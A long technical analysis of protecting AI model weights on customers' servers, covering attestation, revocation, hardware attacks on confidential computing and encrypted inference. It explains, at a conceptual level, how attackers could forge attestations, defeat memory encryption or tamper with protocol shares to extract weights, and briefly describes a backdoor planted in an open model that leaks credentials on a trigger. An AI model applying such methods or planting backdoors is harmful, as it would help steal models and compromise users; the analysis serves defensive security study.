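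The signatures alone aren't enough, because a customer could write a more permissive manifest and sign it with its own keys. The key service therefore records the manifest it has accepted and ignores any other that a server presents. Key release works much as in the white paper's design, except that the key service also sends the server a single-use value, called a challenge, to include in its attestation.

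The standard also requires the server to keep renewing its permission, at intervals that the manifest's authors choose. If it doesn't, the program has to stop answering and erase its key. To *revoke* a customer's access, the owner refuses the next renewal. The white paper's design would need this kind of self-stopping loader to take a model back from a running server.

OPAQUE published software with the standard, along with 91 tests of the rules' logic, and the software passes all of them. In a public example, the key service releases a key to a server with an approved fingerprint and refuses a server with a different fingerprint. But the example involves no AI model and runs as an ordinary program on one computer, with made-up attestation evidence and a placeholder key. The 91 tests also use made-up certificates, and they skip the cryptographic check of the GPU's evidence, which is a large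 gap for AI models.

OPAQUE says it also ran the exchange on real hardware, using an Nvidia H100 and servers with AMD and Intel processors in Microsoft's and Google's clouds. That is better evidence that the parts work together, but it comes from the company that wrote the standard. It also gives an owner little evidence of how well the system would withstand a customer who is trying to break in.

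Like Pattern Labs and Anthropic, Siddique warns that attestation doesn't make the approved program safe. He also acknowledges that the published software's record of erasing a key doesn't prove that the key has gone from the machine's memory. Help Net Security adds that the standard can't detect attestations forged with a stolen chip key.

### Revoking access with and without a network

Google's connected version has a mechanism similar to OPAQUE's renewals. The server and Google exchange a regular signal, which Google Cloud calls a heartbeat, to keep the attestation current. If the signal stops for more than 30 minutes, even because the customer disconnected the server, the confidential virtual machines shut down until contact resumes. Google could presumably cut off a customer by refusing the signal, although its documentation describes the heartbeat as a security check and doesn't mention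 revocation.

The timer works only if the customer can't interfere with it. If the untrusted side of the server were responsible for shutting down the virtual machines, a customer with administrator rights could prevent the shutdown. The timer therefore has to be inside the TEE. A reliable clock has to be there too, because the host could falsely report that no time has passed. Siddique also mentions the need for a suitable time source. Google doesn't document how it handles either problem.

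An air-gapped server doesn't rely on a signal that Google could refuse to send. Google Cloud's *Sovereign Cloud* promises customers that they can operate the air-gapped version indefinitely and that Google can't shut it down remotely. Google Cloud's *Delivering a secure, open, and sovereign digital world* explains that this is because no physical connection exists. The promise covers the platform as a whole. Google could still set an expiry date for Gemini on it, but neither statement mentions one.

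An expiry date is the main tool an owner has left. The owner could issue a permit for 90 days and have somebody bring the next one on a disk. If the owner decides to cut off a customer the day after delivering a permit, the model still runs for 89 more days, whereas a 30-minute heartbeat would stop it the same morning. A shorter permit reduces the delay but requires more visits, and a customer that misses a visit because of a war or a border closure loses its model when it may need it most.

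The permit's limit also has to hold when the customer is dishonest. If the TEE counts answers instead of days, it doesn't need a clock, but it has to store the count. A customer who copies the disk on the first day and restores the copy later could reset the count, unless the hardware has a counter that can only go up. The owner also can't withdraw approval from an old, flawed loader until someone delivers a new list.

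Restarting an air-gapped server is also difficult because it can't get the key from the owner's key service. Either the key is kept on site in some protected form or somebody has to bring it after every power cut. Cirrascale, an American company that resells Gemini on a Dell server with eight GPUs, appears to have dealt with at least part of this. *Google's Gemini can now run on a single air-gapped server* (2026) reports that the model vanishes when the server is unplugged, and that tampering with the machine switches it off and marks it for return. The server can reconnect briefly over a private link for updates, which would also give Google a chance to refuse it. These are a reseller's claims, and an attacker would mainly care about what happens to the weights between the start of the tampering and the shutdown.

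Revocation also can't recover a copy that has already leaked, since whoever runs that copy doesn't need a permit.

As with any model that runs offline, the owner can't monitor for distillation. Dell's *A Partnership Made for Data Control* advertises Gemini with one licence fee per server, so the customer can ask as many questions as the hardware allows. If a server generates 10,000 tokens a second across all users, it produces a billion in about 28 hours. Within days, its output would reach the billions of tokens cited in US agencies' accusations against Chinese firms. But Google can choose its customers carefully, and an intelligence agency is unlikely to sell an imitation of Gemini.

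### The customer's objections

A company that can revoke a model can also shut it down remotely, and many customers buy their own servers to avoid this. Tarre (2026) reports in *Google expands on-premises AI for sovereign data needs* that some organisations fear relying on foreign companies for critical services, and that operators of essential services want to be less exposed to global disruption. For them, a model that stops after half an hour without contact with an American company has much the same weakness as a hosted one. An ordinary network failure can stop it, even if the server, data and users are all in one building.

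Google meets this objection with the air-gapped version, but gives up its own control. It may be more comfortable with this because many of the buyers are governments. Shirodkar notes that the US government has authorised the air-gapped product for Secret and Top Secret work. Places that do such work have guards and strict rules about who can touch a server. A few of these customers are also among the organisations most able to take a chip apart, and with them Google relies more on good faith and contracts than on the hardware.

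Customers also have limited control over when the model changes. Entrepreneur's *Nvidia's Open Weight Letter Is More About AI Sovereignty Than Anything* gives the example of a company that tested a model on hundreds of its own cases before an update changed the format or tone of the answers. With open weights, the company can keep the old version for as long as it likes. A Gemini customer with a connected server depends on Google's software update schedule, while one with an air-gapped server has more control because nothing changes until somebody brings in an update.

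Hiding the weights also prevents customers from inspecting them for a *backdoor*, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a certain trigger. Customers can still test how the model behaves, but Microsoft and Nvidia warn that no amount of behavioural testing shows what a model file is, in a paper described by Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* (2026). They recommend checking a cryptographic signature to confirm that the file is the one its developer published. A TEE could make this check for weights that the customer never sees, but the customer would still have to trust the developer.

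The customer of a closed model cannot search its weights for backdoors, but nobody yet has a reliable way to find backdoors even with the weights. Researchers at ProjectDiscovery hid one in an open model from Alibaba, using a public dataset and a rented GPU. When triggered, the model gave away a project's login credentials. The researchers believe that almost nothing companies run today would detect such a change. In another experiment, reported by Help Net Security, attackers needed to alter only about 0.02% of a model's weights.

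Protecting its own data is a stronger reason for a customer to accept a sealed model. The Atlantic Council's *The best AI you can own is Chinese* describes how a judge ordered OpenAI in January 2026 to give twenty million ChatGPT conversations, with identifying details removed, to news organisations that were suing it. OpenAI could comply because the conversations were on its servers. If customers had sent the same questions to servers in their own buildings, OpenAI would have had nothing to hand over, unless the software kept copies for OpenAI.

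The customer has to verify that last condition, and the TEE makes this harder because it hides the model's working memory from the customer's security tools. In the connected version, the same machine also has a permanent connection to Google. The customer can limit where the traffic goes and measure how much there is, but can't read encrypted messages. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's answer was to let the client inspect the source code and build the program itself. Google doesn't mention such an arrangement in its description of the connected version. An air gap is a simpler solution because it removes the connection over which data could leave.

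Customers who reject these conditions can choose an open-weight model. According to the Atlantic Council, one index ranked Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, fourth among all models in mid-July 2026. Moonshot had promised to publish the model's weights that month. But even at half a byte each, Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion weights take up 1.4 terabytes, more than the eight GPUs in Google's certified server can hold. The customer would also have to provide the safeguards and monitoring that usually come with a closed model.

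## TEE.fail: what physical access to the machine changes

The server designs in the last two sections release the key that decrypts the weights only to a machine with a valid attestation. In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and a small company announced that someone who can open a server can steal the key that signs its attestations. An unprotected computer can then pass as a protected one.

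In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues attached a device to the memory of recent Intel and AMD servers to record the encrypted data going in and out. Earlier work had put the cost of such equipment at around $170,000. Theirs, much of it second-hand, cost under $1,000, and they believe a hobbyist could do the same. They also needed control of the server's operating system, which a customer who owns the server already has.

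### Encryption that repeats itself

The TEEs in these servers encrypt whatever they write to memory, so the device recorded only ciphertext, the scrambled form of the data. But the encryption is *deterministic*, meaning that writing the same value to the same address with the same key always produces the same ciphertext.

Suppose a program keeps writing "yes" or "no" to one address. An observer might see the following, depending on whether the processor also mixes a count of the writes into the encryption:

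| Write | Value | Deterministic ciphertext | Ciphertext with a counter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | no | 83 | 83 |
| 2 | yes | 27 | 51 |
| 3 | yes | 27 | 09 |
| 4 | no | 83 | 64 |

The observer learns from the deterministic ciphertexts that writes 1 and 4 hold the same value, as do writes 2 and 3. If the program always begins with "no", the observer can read the whole sequence without breaking the cipher. The ciphertexts made with the counter show no pattern.

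Signing software is vulnerable to this because each signature uses a secret number, which the software processes a few bits at a time. For each group of bits, it fetches one of a small set of stored values. The observer can't decrypt those values but can recognise which one the software fetched. This lets the observer reconstruct the secret number and from it the signing key, which took only one signature on Intel's servers.

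The same method wouldn't read the weights out of memory. According to Intel's security notice *TEE.fail* (2025), the attack builds a dictionary for "low entropy" data, meaning data with few likely values. The cipher handles 16 bytes at a time, or eight weights of two bytes each, which have $2^{128}$ possible combinations, too many for any dictionary to hold. Other researchers showed in 2024 that repeats among a model's intermediate results can still leak something about its weights, but Chuang and colleagues targeted keys.

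### From a stolen key to the weights

Intel certifies a key in each server, and that key certifies a second key, which signs the attestation reports. Chuang and colleagues extracted the first key from a machine that Intel's own checks rated fully up to date. They could then certify their own signing keys and put anything they liked in a report. In one test, they put in a nonsensical fingerprint and the report still passed at Intel's highest level of trust, according to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, an essay by an employee of the blockchain company Ritual. The essay puts the attack time at about 15 minutes.

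In the Pattern Labs and Anthropic design, every customer already has the encrypted weights and needs only the data key. A thief with a stolen Intel key could sign a fake report containing the approved loader's fingerprint and the thief's own public key. The key service would find a valid signature and a fingerprint on its list, so it would encrypt the data key with the thief's public key. The usual protection against replaying an old report wouldn't help, because this report is new. The thief could then decrypt an exact, reusable copy of the weights without ever loading them into a TEE.

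The stolen key doesn't have to come from the server that runs the model. If the key service accepts any genuine Intel server, a key from a machine bought at auction works just as well.

Chuang and colleagues didn't steal a commercial model this way. The closest case among their targets is Secret Network, a blockchain whose computers all keep the same master key inside Intel TEEs. They extracted a private key from one computer's TEE and used it to obtain the master key for the whole network, without needing to forge an attestation. Similarly, if a model owner sends the same weights to every customer, an attacker who extracts them from one customer's TEE has the weights that every customer uses.

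Intel's attestation keys are exposed because they are held in main memory (Sakurai 2026, *TEE Anchor*). The result on AMD's newest processors was narrower. Chuang and colleagues extracted signing keys from ordinary encryption software running inside a protected virtual machine. AMD had added a feature that hides ciphertexts from the host's software, but it doesn't hide them from a device attached to the memory itself. A loader also uses a private key to unwrap the data key, so a similar attack might work on it, though Chuang and colleagues didn't test one.

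### What happened to Nvidia's attestation

A server with an Nvidia GPU has to produce two reports, one from the GPU and one from the processor's TEE. Because Chuang and colleagues could forge the processor's report, they were able to present a genuine report from a GPU in a different computer as their own, without stealing a GPU's signing key. Their machine then passed Nvidia's attestation while it ran programs, including an interface for a language model, without any TEE protection.

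TEE.fail describes recording traffic to the server's memory and doesn't show that anyone can read a GPU's memory. A thief can still get the weights, because in the arrangement Nvidia uses, the weights reach the processor's TEE before the GPU. In a forged setup, that TEE is an ordinary program under the thief's control, so the thief can save the weights as soon as the program decrypts them, with or without a GPU.

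The white paper's other arrangement, in which the accelerator obtains the key itself, would probably be more secure. An attacker who presented a report borrowed from another GPU would then receive a key that only that GPU could use. The owner would still depend on each GPU's own signing key staying secret.

### A cheaper device that changes what the processor reads

TEE.fail only observed memory traffic. In September 2026, *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) disclosed an attack that interferes with it, using a device that costs under $200, takes minutes to install and blocks selected writes to memory. If a TEE tries to replace "access allowed" with "access denied" and the device blocks that write, the processor later reads "access allowed". The old entry decrypts without an error because the TEE encrypted it earlier. Server TEEs lack *freshness* protection, so the processor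 can't tell whether encrypted data is the latest version.

On Intel's servers, the researchers used this to switch somebody else's protected virtual machine into debug mode. They then copied its memory in plaintext and restored the original data, so the victim noticed nothing. This threatens weights more directly than TEE.fail does, because the attacker would copy any weights in the virtual machine's memory.

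They also started a virtual machine of their own and overwrote the record of its fingerprint with that of a trusted program. The chip then signed a report identifying the machine as running that program, when it could have contained any backdoor. A key service would have accepted the report and sent the machine the key to the weights. Intel's stronger optional mode, cryptographic integrity, prevents the switch to debug mode on another customer's machine, but according to De Meulemeester and colleagues, it doesn't prevent the fingerprint from being forged.

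In this attack, the signature comes from the chip the owner expects, and the attacker doesn't steal a key. The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) reports that earlier active devices of this kind worked only on an older generation of memory. The effect on AMD's servers is more limited, according to SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses*.

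### "Out of scope"

Intel and AMD both responded to TEE.fail on the day it was published. Intel said the research didn't change its position that such physical attacks are out of scope. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) gave the same reason for planning no mitigations. SC Media reports that both companies responded to DDRop in much the same way a year later. In May 2026, AMD responded to research on side channels with *TDXRay* (2026), which put those outside its threat model too and advised developers to write software that doesn't reveal secrets through its memory accesses.

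The companies' position is consistent with the limits they published before the attacks. But they don't promise to protect a model owner's weights on a machine in a customer's building if the customer opens the case. Nvidia's confidential computing has the same gap because it relies on these companies' processors.

Carrying out the attack on the customer's premises also removes most of the practical difficulties. The TEE.fail equipment was bulky and slowed the server's memory, which somebody in a data centre might notice, but the model owner has no staff in the customer's server room. The customer can take weeks and practise on a spare machine. If the model cost millions to train, the Confidential Computing Consortium's aim of making attacks uneconomic can't be met at these prices.

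Most customers would probably never try the attack. A bank, for example, could lose contracts and its licence, and it bought the server to use the model. But an employee with a key to the server room might try it, and the model's owner has no say in whom the bank hires.

The vendors' position makes more sense in a cloud. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* describes Google's data centres as having armed guards, biometric checks and six layers of physical access control, so a stranger is unlikely to get near a server. The remaining attackers are people with a reason to be there. KU Leuven (2025), the Belgian university whose researchers built an earlier device called Battering RAM, mentions maintenance staff and large-scale government surveillance. De Meulemeester and colleagues add tampering before delivery and access compelled by law enforcement. With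 DDRop, an attacker needs only one short visit and can do everything afterwards through software.

Cloud customers use confidential computing partly so that they don't have to trust the provider. But because it doesn't cover physical attacks, they have to trust the provider's physical security instead of its administrators. That is still an improvement for customers worried about hacked administrator accounts, which are far more common than physical attacks by engineers.

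Guards help only if the key service can verify that a machine is in a guarded location, and it may not be able to. The Ritual employee points out that Google publishes the start-up software for its protected virtual machines. Anyone can run that software on a server in a basement and get an Intel attestation that looks like one from Google's cloud, because the report doesn't carry Google's signature. Microsoft's cloud does add its own signature. The essay mentions work on a similar link for Google's cloud in mid-2026, but doesn't say whether it would cover every kind of machine.

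### Attacks that leave the case closed

Some recent attacks on AI hardware don't involve opening the machine, and they differ a good deal in whether they yield weights.

ModelSpy, which Xiao, Feng and colleagues (2026) presented at the NDSS security conference, recovers a model's architecture from the faint radio emissions of the GPU running it. Different kinds of layer use memory differently, and those patterns show up in the signal. According to Popular Science, the researchers tested five consumer GPUs and identified which layer was running with up to 97.6% accuracy. Accuracy was still 86.7% at five metres, and a concrete wall in between made little difference. ModelSpy doesn't recover the weights, so it can help someone build a surrogate but doesn't give them a reusable copy. It would be most useful to an outsider, since a customer who owns the machine has easier ways to study it.

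A flaw in AMD's servers is much more serious for weights. Schlüter, Wech and Shinde (2026), in *FABRICKED*, showed that a malicious host can misdirect traffic inside the processor so that its security chip treats the protection as set up when it isn't. They could then read and change any of a protected virtual machine's memory and forge its attestation. An attacker could therefore read any weights in that memory, and a forged attestation could unlock others. According to Tom's Hardware, the attack needs no physical access and worked every time, and AMD has issued firmware updates.

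AMD treats this as a flaw to fix because it is a software attack, but fixes take time to arrive. The Hacker News (2026) describes two later attacks by the ETH Zurich team, Mior and Skyfall. AMD dated its first fixes August 12 but planned to give server makers the full platform firmware only in November for Skyfall and in December for Mior. A model owner can refuse to release keys to servers with old firmware, but that means refusing customers who don't yet have newer firmware to install.

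The refusal also works only if servers report their firmware versions accurately. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes a software attack on EPYC Milan, an older AMD server processor, that extracts the secret from which the chip derives its attestation keys. Someone with that secret could presumably sign a report that falsely lists the latest firmware, as the paper's title suggests. The consequence for a key service is the same as with TEE.fail, but the attack doesn't require physical access to the memory.

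On phones and other small devices, the accelerator itself can be the weak point. *Speed Kills* (Danduri and Machiry, 2026) examined seven accelerators, from Google, Nvidia, Hailo, Texas Instruments, NXP, AWS and Rockchip. On six of them, a malicious app could use the accelerator to do things the app had no permission to do, such as accessing other programs' memory. The paper puts the number of affected devices at over 100 million, across more than 128 chip designs.

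The study reports a way to access memory, but no theft of weights. One app could use it to steal a model that another app keeps in ordinary memory. TZ-LLM and ASGARD are less exposed because both restrict which memory the accelerator can reach and when. The finding suggests that their designers were right not to trust the accelerator, and that any error in those restrictions could matter. An attacker who opens a phone may have an easier job than one who opens a server, because TrustZone doesn't encrypt memory.

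### Encryption with a memory

The obvious remedy for TEE.fail is encryption that changes with every write, even when the data is the same. The TEE that Intel once sold in its consumer processors worked this way, but it covered at most 512 megabytes of memory. Chuang and colleagues explain that Intel moved to deterministic encryption so that server TEEs could cover up to a terabyte.

A rough calculation shows why size is a problem. If the processor kept a 7-byte counter for every 64-byte block, a terabyte of memory would need

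$$\frac{10^{12}\ \text{bytes}}{64\ \text{bytes}}\times7\ \text{bytes}\approx109\ \text{GB}$$

of counters. These don't fit inside the processor, so they have to go into the same memory that the attacker can tamper with, and the processor has to protect them as well. Every access to data then brings further accesses to check the counters. In return, trustworthy counters would also stop DDRop, because an old value would carry an old count.

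According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel has indicated that it can't change the encryption on existing processors through an update. They expect the attack to remain possible for the foreseeable future. Sakurai also thinks it is unrealistic, as of 2026, to wait for a hardware fix. Companies will probably use the servers they buy now for years, so many vulnerable processors would remain in use even if one with a fix came out next year.

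### Knowing which machine it is

If the hardware can't resist physical attack, the model's owner can still require machines that attackers can't reach. Each processor has a unique identity number, which appears in its attestation report or the certificates behind it. An organisation can sign a list of the processors in its own guarded buildings, and a key service can then refuse all others. A report forged with a key stolen from a server elsewhere fails this check, because the manufacturer's certificate ties that key to the number of a processor that isn't on the list.

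Several schemes of this kind exist, and Sakurai compares them:

| Scheme | Who vouches for the machine | Processors | Status in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMD VLEK | A cloud provider registered with AMD | AMD | Part of AMD's platform, meant for cloud providers |
| Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements | The machine's owner | Intel | Shipped with Intel's attestation software |
| Proof of Cloud Alliance | Several organisations, by majority vote | Identified by chip number | Shared registry |
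| Data Center Execution Assurance | The cloud provider, through a separate security chip or its virtual equivalent | Intel, in the published test | Research design |
| TEE Anchor | Any organisation | Intel, AMD and Arm | Open-source prototype |

The check takes little time. In Sakurai's tests, TEE Anchor added about 5 milliseconds to an attestation. Rezabek, Mahhouk and colleagues (2025) proposed Data Center Execution Assurance in *Proof of Cloud*. When they tested it on Google's cloud, the security chip's part took 300 to 550 milliseconds, which is negligible for a server that fetches its key once. It is harder to establish that a machine is where its owner says it is. The Proof of Cloud Alliance has members visit and witness machines, among other measures.

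This repairs much of what TEE.fail broke for a model in a cloud, but it does much less on a customer's premises. The model's owner can register the customer's server, and Google may be doing this, since it already collects the identification numbers of servers that run the connected version of Gemini. Registration stops a thief from using a machine bought at auction. But the registered machine is in the customer's building, and a customer who attacks it gets reports with an approved number. With DDRop, the reports even carry the chip's real signature. Sakurai and every scheme that relies on guards exclude from their threat models anyone who can physically reach a registered machine. Proof of location has the same gap, because it can confirm that the server is in the customer's data centre, but the customer can reach it there.

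Quick revocation helps with machines that the owner knows are compromised. Under TEE Anchor, the organisation that registered a machine can remove it from the list itself, without waiting for the manufacturer to withdraw the chip's certificate, which can take a while. Under Intel's scheme, resetting a server gives it a new identity number, so reports forged under the old number stop passing. Neither measure detects a theft. The Intel server whose key Chuang and colleagues extracted kept its "up to date" status, and a thief needs only one response from a key service to get the weights.

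### Sealing the box

The remaining defense is the enclosure. A *tamper-evident* case shows that somebody has opened it, which is useful for a voting machine or a parcel but too late for weights, which the thief may already have copied. A *tamper-responsive* case detects the intrusion and erases the keys and the memory before the intruder can attach anything. RAND's demand for physical protection at its upper levels suggests a tamper-responsive case, as does its proposed sealed device.

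An enclosure works only if the key service accepts just those chips that the owner has sealed into cases and registered on a list. Otherwise, a customer could forge an attestation report with a key from an unsealed server, without having to defeat a case. The owner or somebody trustworthy also has to do the sealing, since a device that a supplier planted earlier would already be inside the case.

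Of the products described so far, Cirrascale's air-gapped Gemini server comes closest. The company says it switches off when someone tampers with it. That may not be enough to stop a cold-boot attack, though the memory's encryption would help. A model owner would also want to know how well the case resists a customer who has bought several of the servers and can ruin all but the last.

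## Encrypted computation: inference without trusted hardware

TEE.fail and DDRop threaten weights because the unencrypted weights, or the keys to them, have to exist somewhere inside the customer's machine. Cryptographic methods can compute on numbers that stay encrypted throughout, so opening the machine reveals nothing useful. Keeping the weights secret then depends on mathematics rather than on trust in a chip's manufacturer. These methods are slow, however, and much of the research aims to protect the client's questions, which doesn't automatically protect the owner's weights.

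### Calculating on numbers nobody can read

*Homomorphic encryption* lets a computer add and multiply encrypted numbers and get an encrypted result. In a toy version, numbers wrap around at 101 and the client's secret key is 7. To encrypt a number $m$, the client picks a random number $r$ and sends the pair $(r, 7r + m)$.

| Client's number | Random number | What the server receives |
|---|---|---|
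| 4 | 10 | (10, 74) |
| 5 | 20 | (20, 44), because 145 wraps around to 44 |

A server with the weights 2 and 3 multiplies the first pair by 2 and the second by 3, then adds them:

$$2\,(10,74)+3\,(20,44)=(80,280)\equiv(80,78)\pmod{101}$$

The client multiplies 80 by its key and subtracts the result from 78. That gives −482, which wraps around to 23, the same as 2 × 4 + 3 × 5. The server has calculated an encryption of 23 without seeing the 4, the 5 or the 23.

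In this toy example, anyone who guesses one of the client's numbers can work out the key. Real schemes prevent this by adding a small random error to each encryption, which turns the search for the key into a form of the LWE problem that ArrowCloak's designers hoped to rely on. The client also scales its numbers up so that it can round the error away. It might store 4 as 401 and 5 as 499. The result is then 2,299, which the client rounds to 2,300 and reads as 23. Each multiplication uses up some of this room for error, and the server has to restore it with a slow operation called *bootstrapping*. In *TurboFHE* (You, Yang and colleagues, 2026), one bootstrap takes 19 milliseconds on a fast consumer GPU, and a language model needs a great many of them.

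The toy hides the client's numbers, but it gives away the weights. The client knows that it chose 10 and 20 at random, and it gets back 80 and, after decryption, 23. So it can write

$$10w_1+20w_2=80,\qquad 4w_1+5w_2=23$$

and the only solution is 2 and 3. In real schemes the error in the result can leak information about the server's calculation, as Lu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *BumbleBee*, point out. The server therefore has to hide that error, for instance under a much larger random one, before it returns the result.

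A system designed only for the client's privacy may not protect the model's weights. In *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation for Privacy-Preserving Llama 3 8B Inference*, Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026) treat the server's weights as public and say outright that they don't protect them. Their client turns its own tokens into lists of numbers using a table that is part of the model's weights, so a model owner who adopted the system unchanged would be giving that table to every client.

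### Which side holds the weights

In the usual arrangement, the owner keeps the weights on its server and the client sends encrypted questions. If the server hides the error properly, the owner risks little more than with an ordinary hosted model. The client doesn't have to reveal its data, which removes one of the main reasons for wanting the model on its own premises. But because the owner can't read the questions, it can't recognise a request for help with a weapon or a set of prompts typical of distillation, though it can still count questions and close accounts.

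The roles can also be reversed. The owner encrypts the weights with its own key and gives them to the client, which does all the arithmetic. A client with the numbers 4 and 5 can use encryptions of 2 and 3 to calculate an encryption of 23 (4 × 2 + 5 × 3). It can't read the result without the owner's key, so it has to ask the owner to decrypt it. The client can keep the answer private by first adding a random number, such as 50. The owner decrypts 73 and sends it back, and the client subtracts 50.

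The owner therefore has to be online for every answer, so the client can't work offline even though it holds the whole model. The owner also can't tell what it is decrypting. A dishonest client could add 50 to an encrypted weight of 2 and send the result. The owner would return 52, and the client could subtract 50 to recover the weight. If each reply covered 32,000 scores, one for each token in LLaMA's vocabulary, a client could collect 7 billion weights in about 220,000 replies. To prevent this, the owner would need proof that the client had run the agreed calculation, which would make an already slow process slower.

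### BumbleBee: every number in two halves

*Two-party computation* lets two sides calculate something together without showing each other their data. Many such systems split each intermediate number into two *shares*. The client might hold 60 and the server 64, which add up to 124 and wrap around to 23. Each share is a random number, so neither side can work out the 23 from its own share. To produce these shares in the earlier example, the server subtracts a random 64 from the encrypted result before returning it. The client decrypts 60, and the two sides start the next layer from their shares.

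BumbleBee, which researchers at Ant Group, Alibaba and a Chinese state laboratory presented at the NDSS conference in 2025, uses encrypted computation to run language models. The server holds the unencrypted weights and the client holds the question. The client is supposed to learn only the model's architecture and the answer.

For a matrix product, the server can multiply its own shares by the weights without help. The client encrypts its shares, and the server multiplies those homomorphically. To save work, BumbleBee packs many numbers into one polynomial, so that a single encrypted multiplication does many ordinary ones:

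$$(4+5X)(3+2X)=12+23X+10X^2$$

The middle coefficient is the 23 from before. The 12 and the 10 are unneeded by-products, but in earlier systems the server had to send them back too because they were part of the same encrypted package. Lu and colleagues found a fast way to remove the by-products and combine the useful coefficients from many packages into one. For 128 tokens and a 768-by-768 matrix, this reduced the traffic from 30 to 5 megabytes, and the multiplication took half a second.

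The non-linear steps are harder because the two sides can only add and multiply. BumbleBee replaces each curved function with simpler pieces. For example, LLaMA uses a function called SiLU, which is close to zero for very negative inputs and close to the input itself for large positive ones. BumbleBee replaces it with zero below −8, the input itself above 4, and two polynomials in between. Neither side knows the input, so they have to choose the right piece without revealing which one it is. They do this with *oblivious transfer*, in which one side offers several messages and the other receives exactly one. The sender doesn't find out which message that was, and the receiver learns nothing about the rest.

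This choice can be slightly wrong without doing harm. The two polynomials nearly agree around the point where they meet, so the comparison can ignore the last digits of the input, which saves some traffic. For exponentials, BumbleBee uses

$$e^x\approx\left(1+\frac{x}{64}\right)^{64}$$

which takes only six squarings. For $x=-1$ it gives 0.365, and the true value is 0.368. Very negative inputs simply become zero. Such approximations did little damage in the tests that Lu and colleagues ran on smaller models. An image classifier's accuracy fell from 73.2% to 72.6%, for example.

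The largest model tested was LLaMA-7B, which ran on two cloud machines with 64 virtual processors each and a local connection of 1 gigabit per second. Producing one token from a prompt of only eight tokens took 7.96 minutes, and the machines exchanged 6.27 gigabytes of data.

| Part of the work | Time | Data exchanged |
|---|---|---|
| Multiplying by the weight matrices | 316 s | 1.2 GB |
| SiLU | 17 s | 2.1 GB |
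| Multiplying numbers one by one, for normalisation and attention | 17 s | 1.9 GB |
| Multiplying two secret matrices, for attention | 12 s | 0.8 GB |
| Everything else | 116 s | 0.3 GB |

The matrix products take most of the time, while the other steps produce most of the traffic. Faster processors would speed up the matrix products but wouldn't reduce the traffic. On a 100-megabit connection, sending the data alone would take about nine minutes per token. If every token took as much time and data as the first, a 100-token answer would take over 13 hours even on the fast connection, and the machines would exchange more than 600 gigabytes.

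Newer systems are faster. For GPT- and BERT-style models, *EncFormer* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) uses GPUs and reports delays 1.3 to 9.8 times shorter than those of earlier systems that combine the same two techniques. Other designers save much more time by letting the client see the numbers passed between layers in shuffled order and do the non-linear steps on them unencrypted. This is risky for the same reason that shuffled weights are. *On the (In-)Security of the Shuffling Defense in the Transformer Secure Inference* (2026) describes an attack, tested on GPT-2 and the smallest Pythia model, that recovers close approximations of the weights from these shuffled numbers.

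Speed claims in this field are hard to compare. Das, Azad and Saxena (2026), in *A Graph-Based Analysis of Comparability, Scale, and Attribution in Private Transformer Inference*, examined 62 systems and found that only one of the 1,891 possible pairs had directly comparable published results. They also found that the largest conventional model run under full protection has stayed at 13 billion weights since 2024. For a model with 70 billion weights, they project between two minutes and several hours per token. Their projection for BumbleBee is 2.3 hours, which may be too high because they start from a slower time for the 7-billion-weight model than Lu and colleagues report. The two-minute projection is for a system called SIGMA and excludes preparation, in which a trusted third party would have to distribute about 1.4 terabytes of single-use key material for each query.

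### Language models under homomorphic encryption

With homomorphic encryption alone, the client sends one encrypted question and waits for one encrypted answer, so a slow connection matters much less. In 2025 Chrapek and colleagues still regarded running a language model this way as out of reach. Several groups did it in 2026, all with the weights on the server:

| Result | Model | Encrypted tokens in the prompt | Hardware | Time to process the prompt |
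|---|---|---|---|---|
| Park and colleagues, January | Llama-2-7B | The last 128 of 4,096 | Eight RTX 4090 GPUs | 85 s |
| Fan and colleagues, September | Llama-3-8B | 128 | One H100 | 366 s |
| TurboFHE, November | Llama-3-8B | 128 | One H100 | 95 s |
| TurboFHE, November | Llama-3-8B | 128 | Eight RTX PRO 6000 GPUs | 21.6 s |

The best time is 20 seconds on eight GPUs, slightly lower than any in the table. According to You and colleagues, it was achieved by a later version of the system in the first row, called Sylph, with experts planning by hand how to divide the work. TurboFHE plans the division automatically and is nearly as fast. Adding GPUs helps only up to a point, because some steps have to wait for one another. With eight GPUs, TurboFHE was a little under four times as fast as with one.

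These times cover reading the prompt but not writing the answer. *Scaling up Privacy-Preserving ML* (Park, Park and colleagues, 2026) is the only paper in the table that reports the time for writing, at 33 seconds per token. A 100-token answer would take 55 minutes on the eight GPUs it used. Its method also leaves most of the prompt unencrypted, which suits a client with a private question about a public document but not a client whose whole document is confidential.

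In *SoK: Private LLM Inference using Approximate Homomorphic Encryption*, Al Badawi, Alexandru and colleagues (2026) estimate that encrypted inference is roughly 10,000 times slower than ordinary inference. By comparison, a TEE on an H100 reduces throughput by 4 to 8%. They consider encrypted inference impractical for many uses in which a person is waiting for the answer. Only a fifth of the implementations they surveyed ran a standard, unmodified model with the whole prompt encrypted.

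Such a delay might be acceptable for an overnight job on a few medical records. The encryption would keep the hospital's records secret, but it would protect the owner's model only about as well as an ordinary hosted service does.

### Clients that break the rules

BumbleBee's guarantee holds only if both sides are *semi-honest*, meaning that they follow the protocol but may study everything they receive. Das and colleagues found that 55 of the 62 systems they examined make this assumption and only four defend against participants who cheat. The assumption is odd for a client who may want to steal the weights, because the client runs its half of the software on its own machine and can change it.

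Suppose the true value between two layers is 4, which the client holds as 60 and the server as 45. If the client uses 61 instead, the value becomes 5. The server can't detect the change because every share looks random. If the next layer multiplies by a weight of 2, the result rises by 2. The client can therefore change numbers deep inside the network, which no ordinary user can do. It can also push them so far above zero that a rule like "replace negative numbers with zero" never takes effect. The network is then mostly plain multiplication, and the first section showed how easily someone who chooses the inputs can work out the weights in that case.

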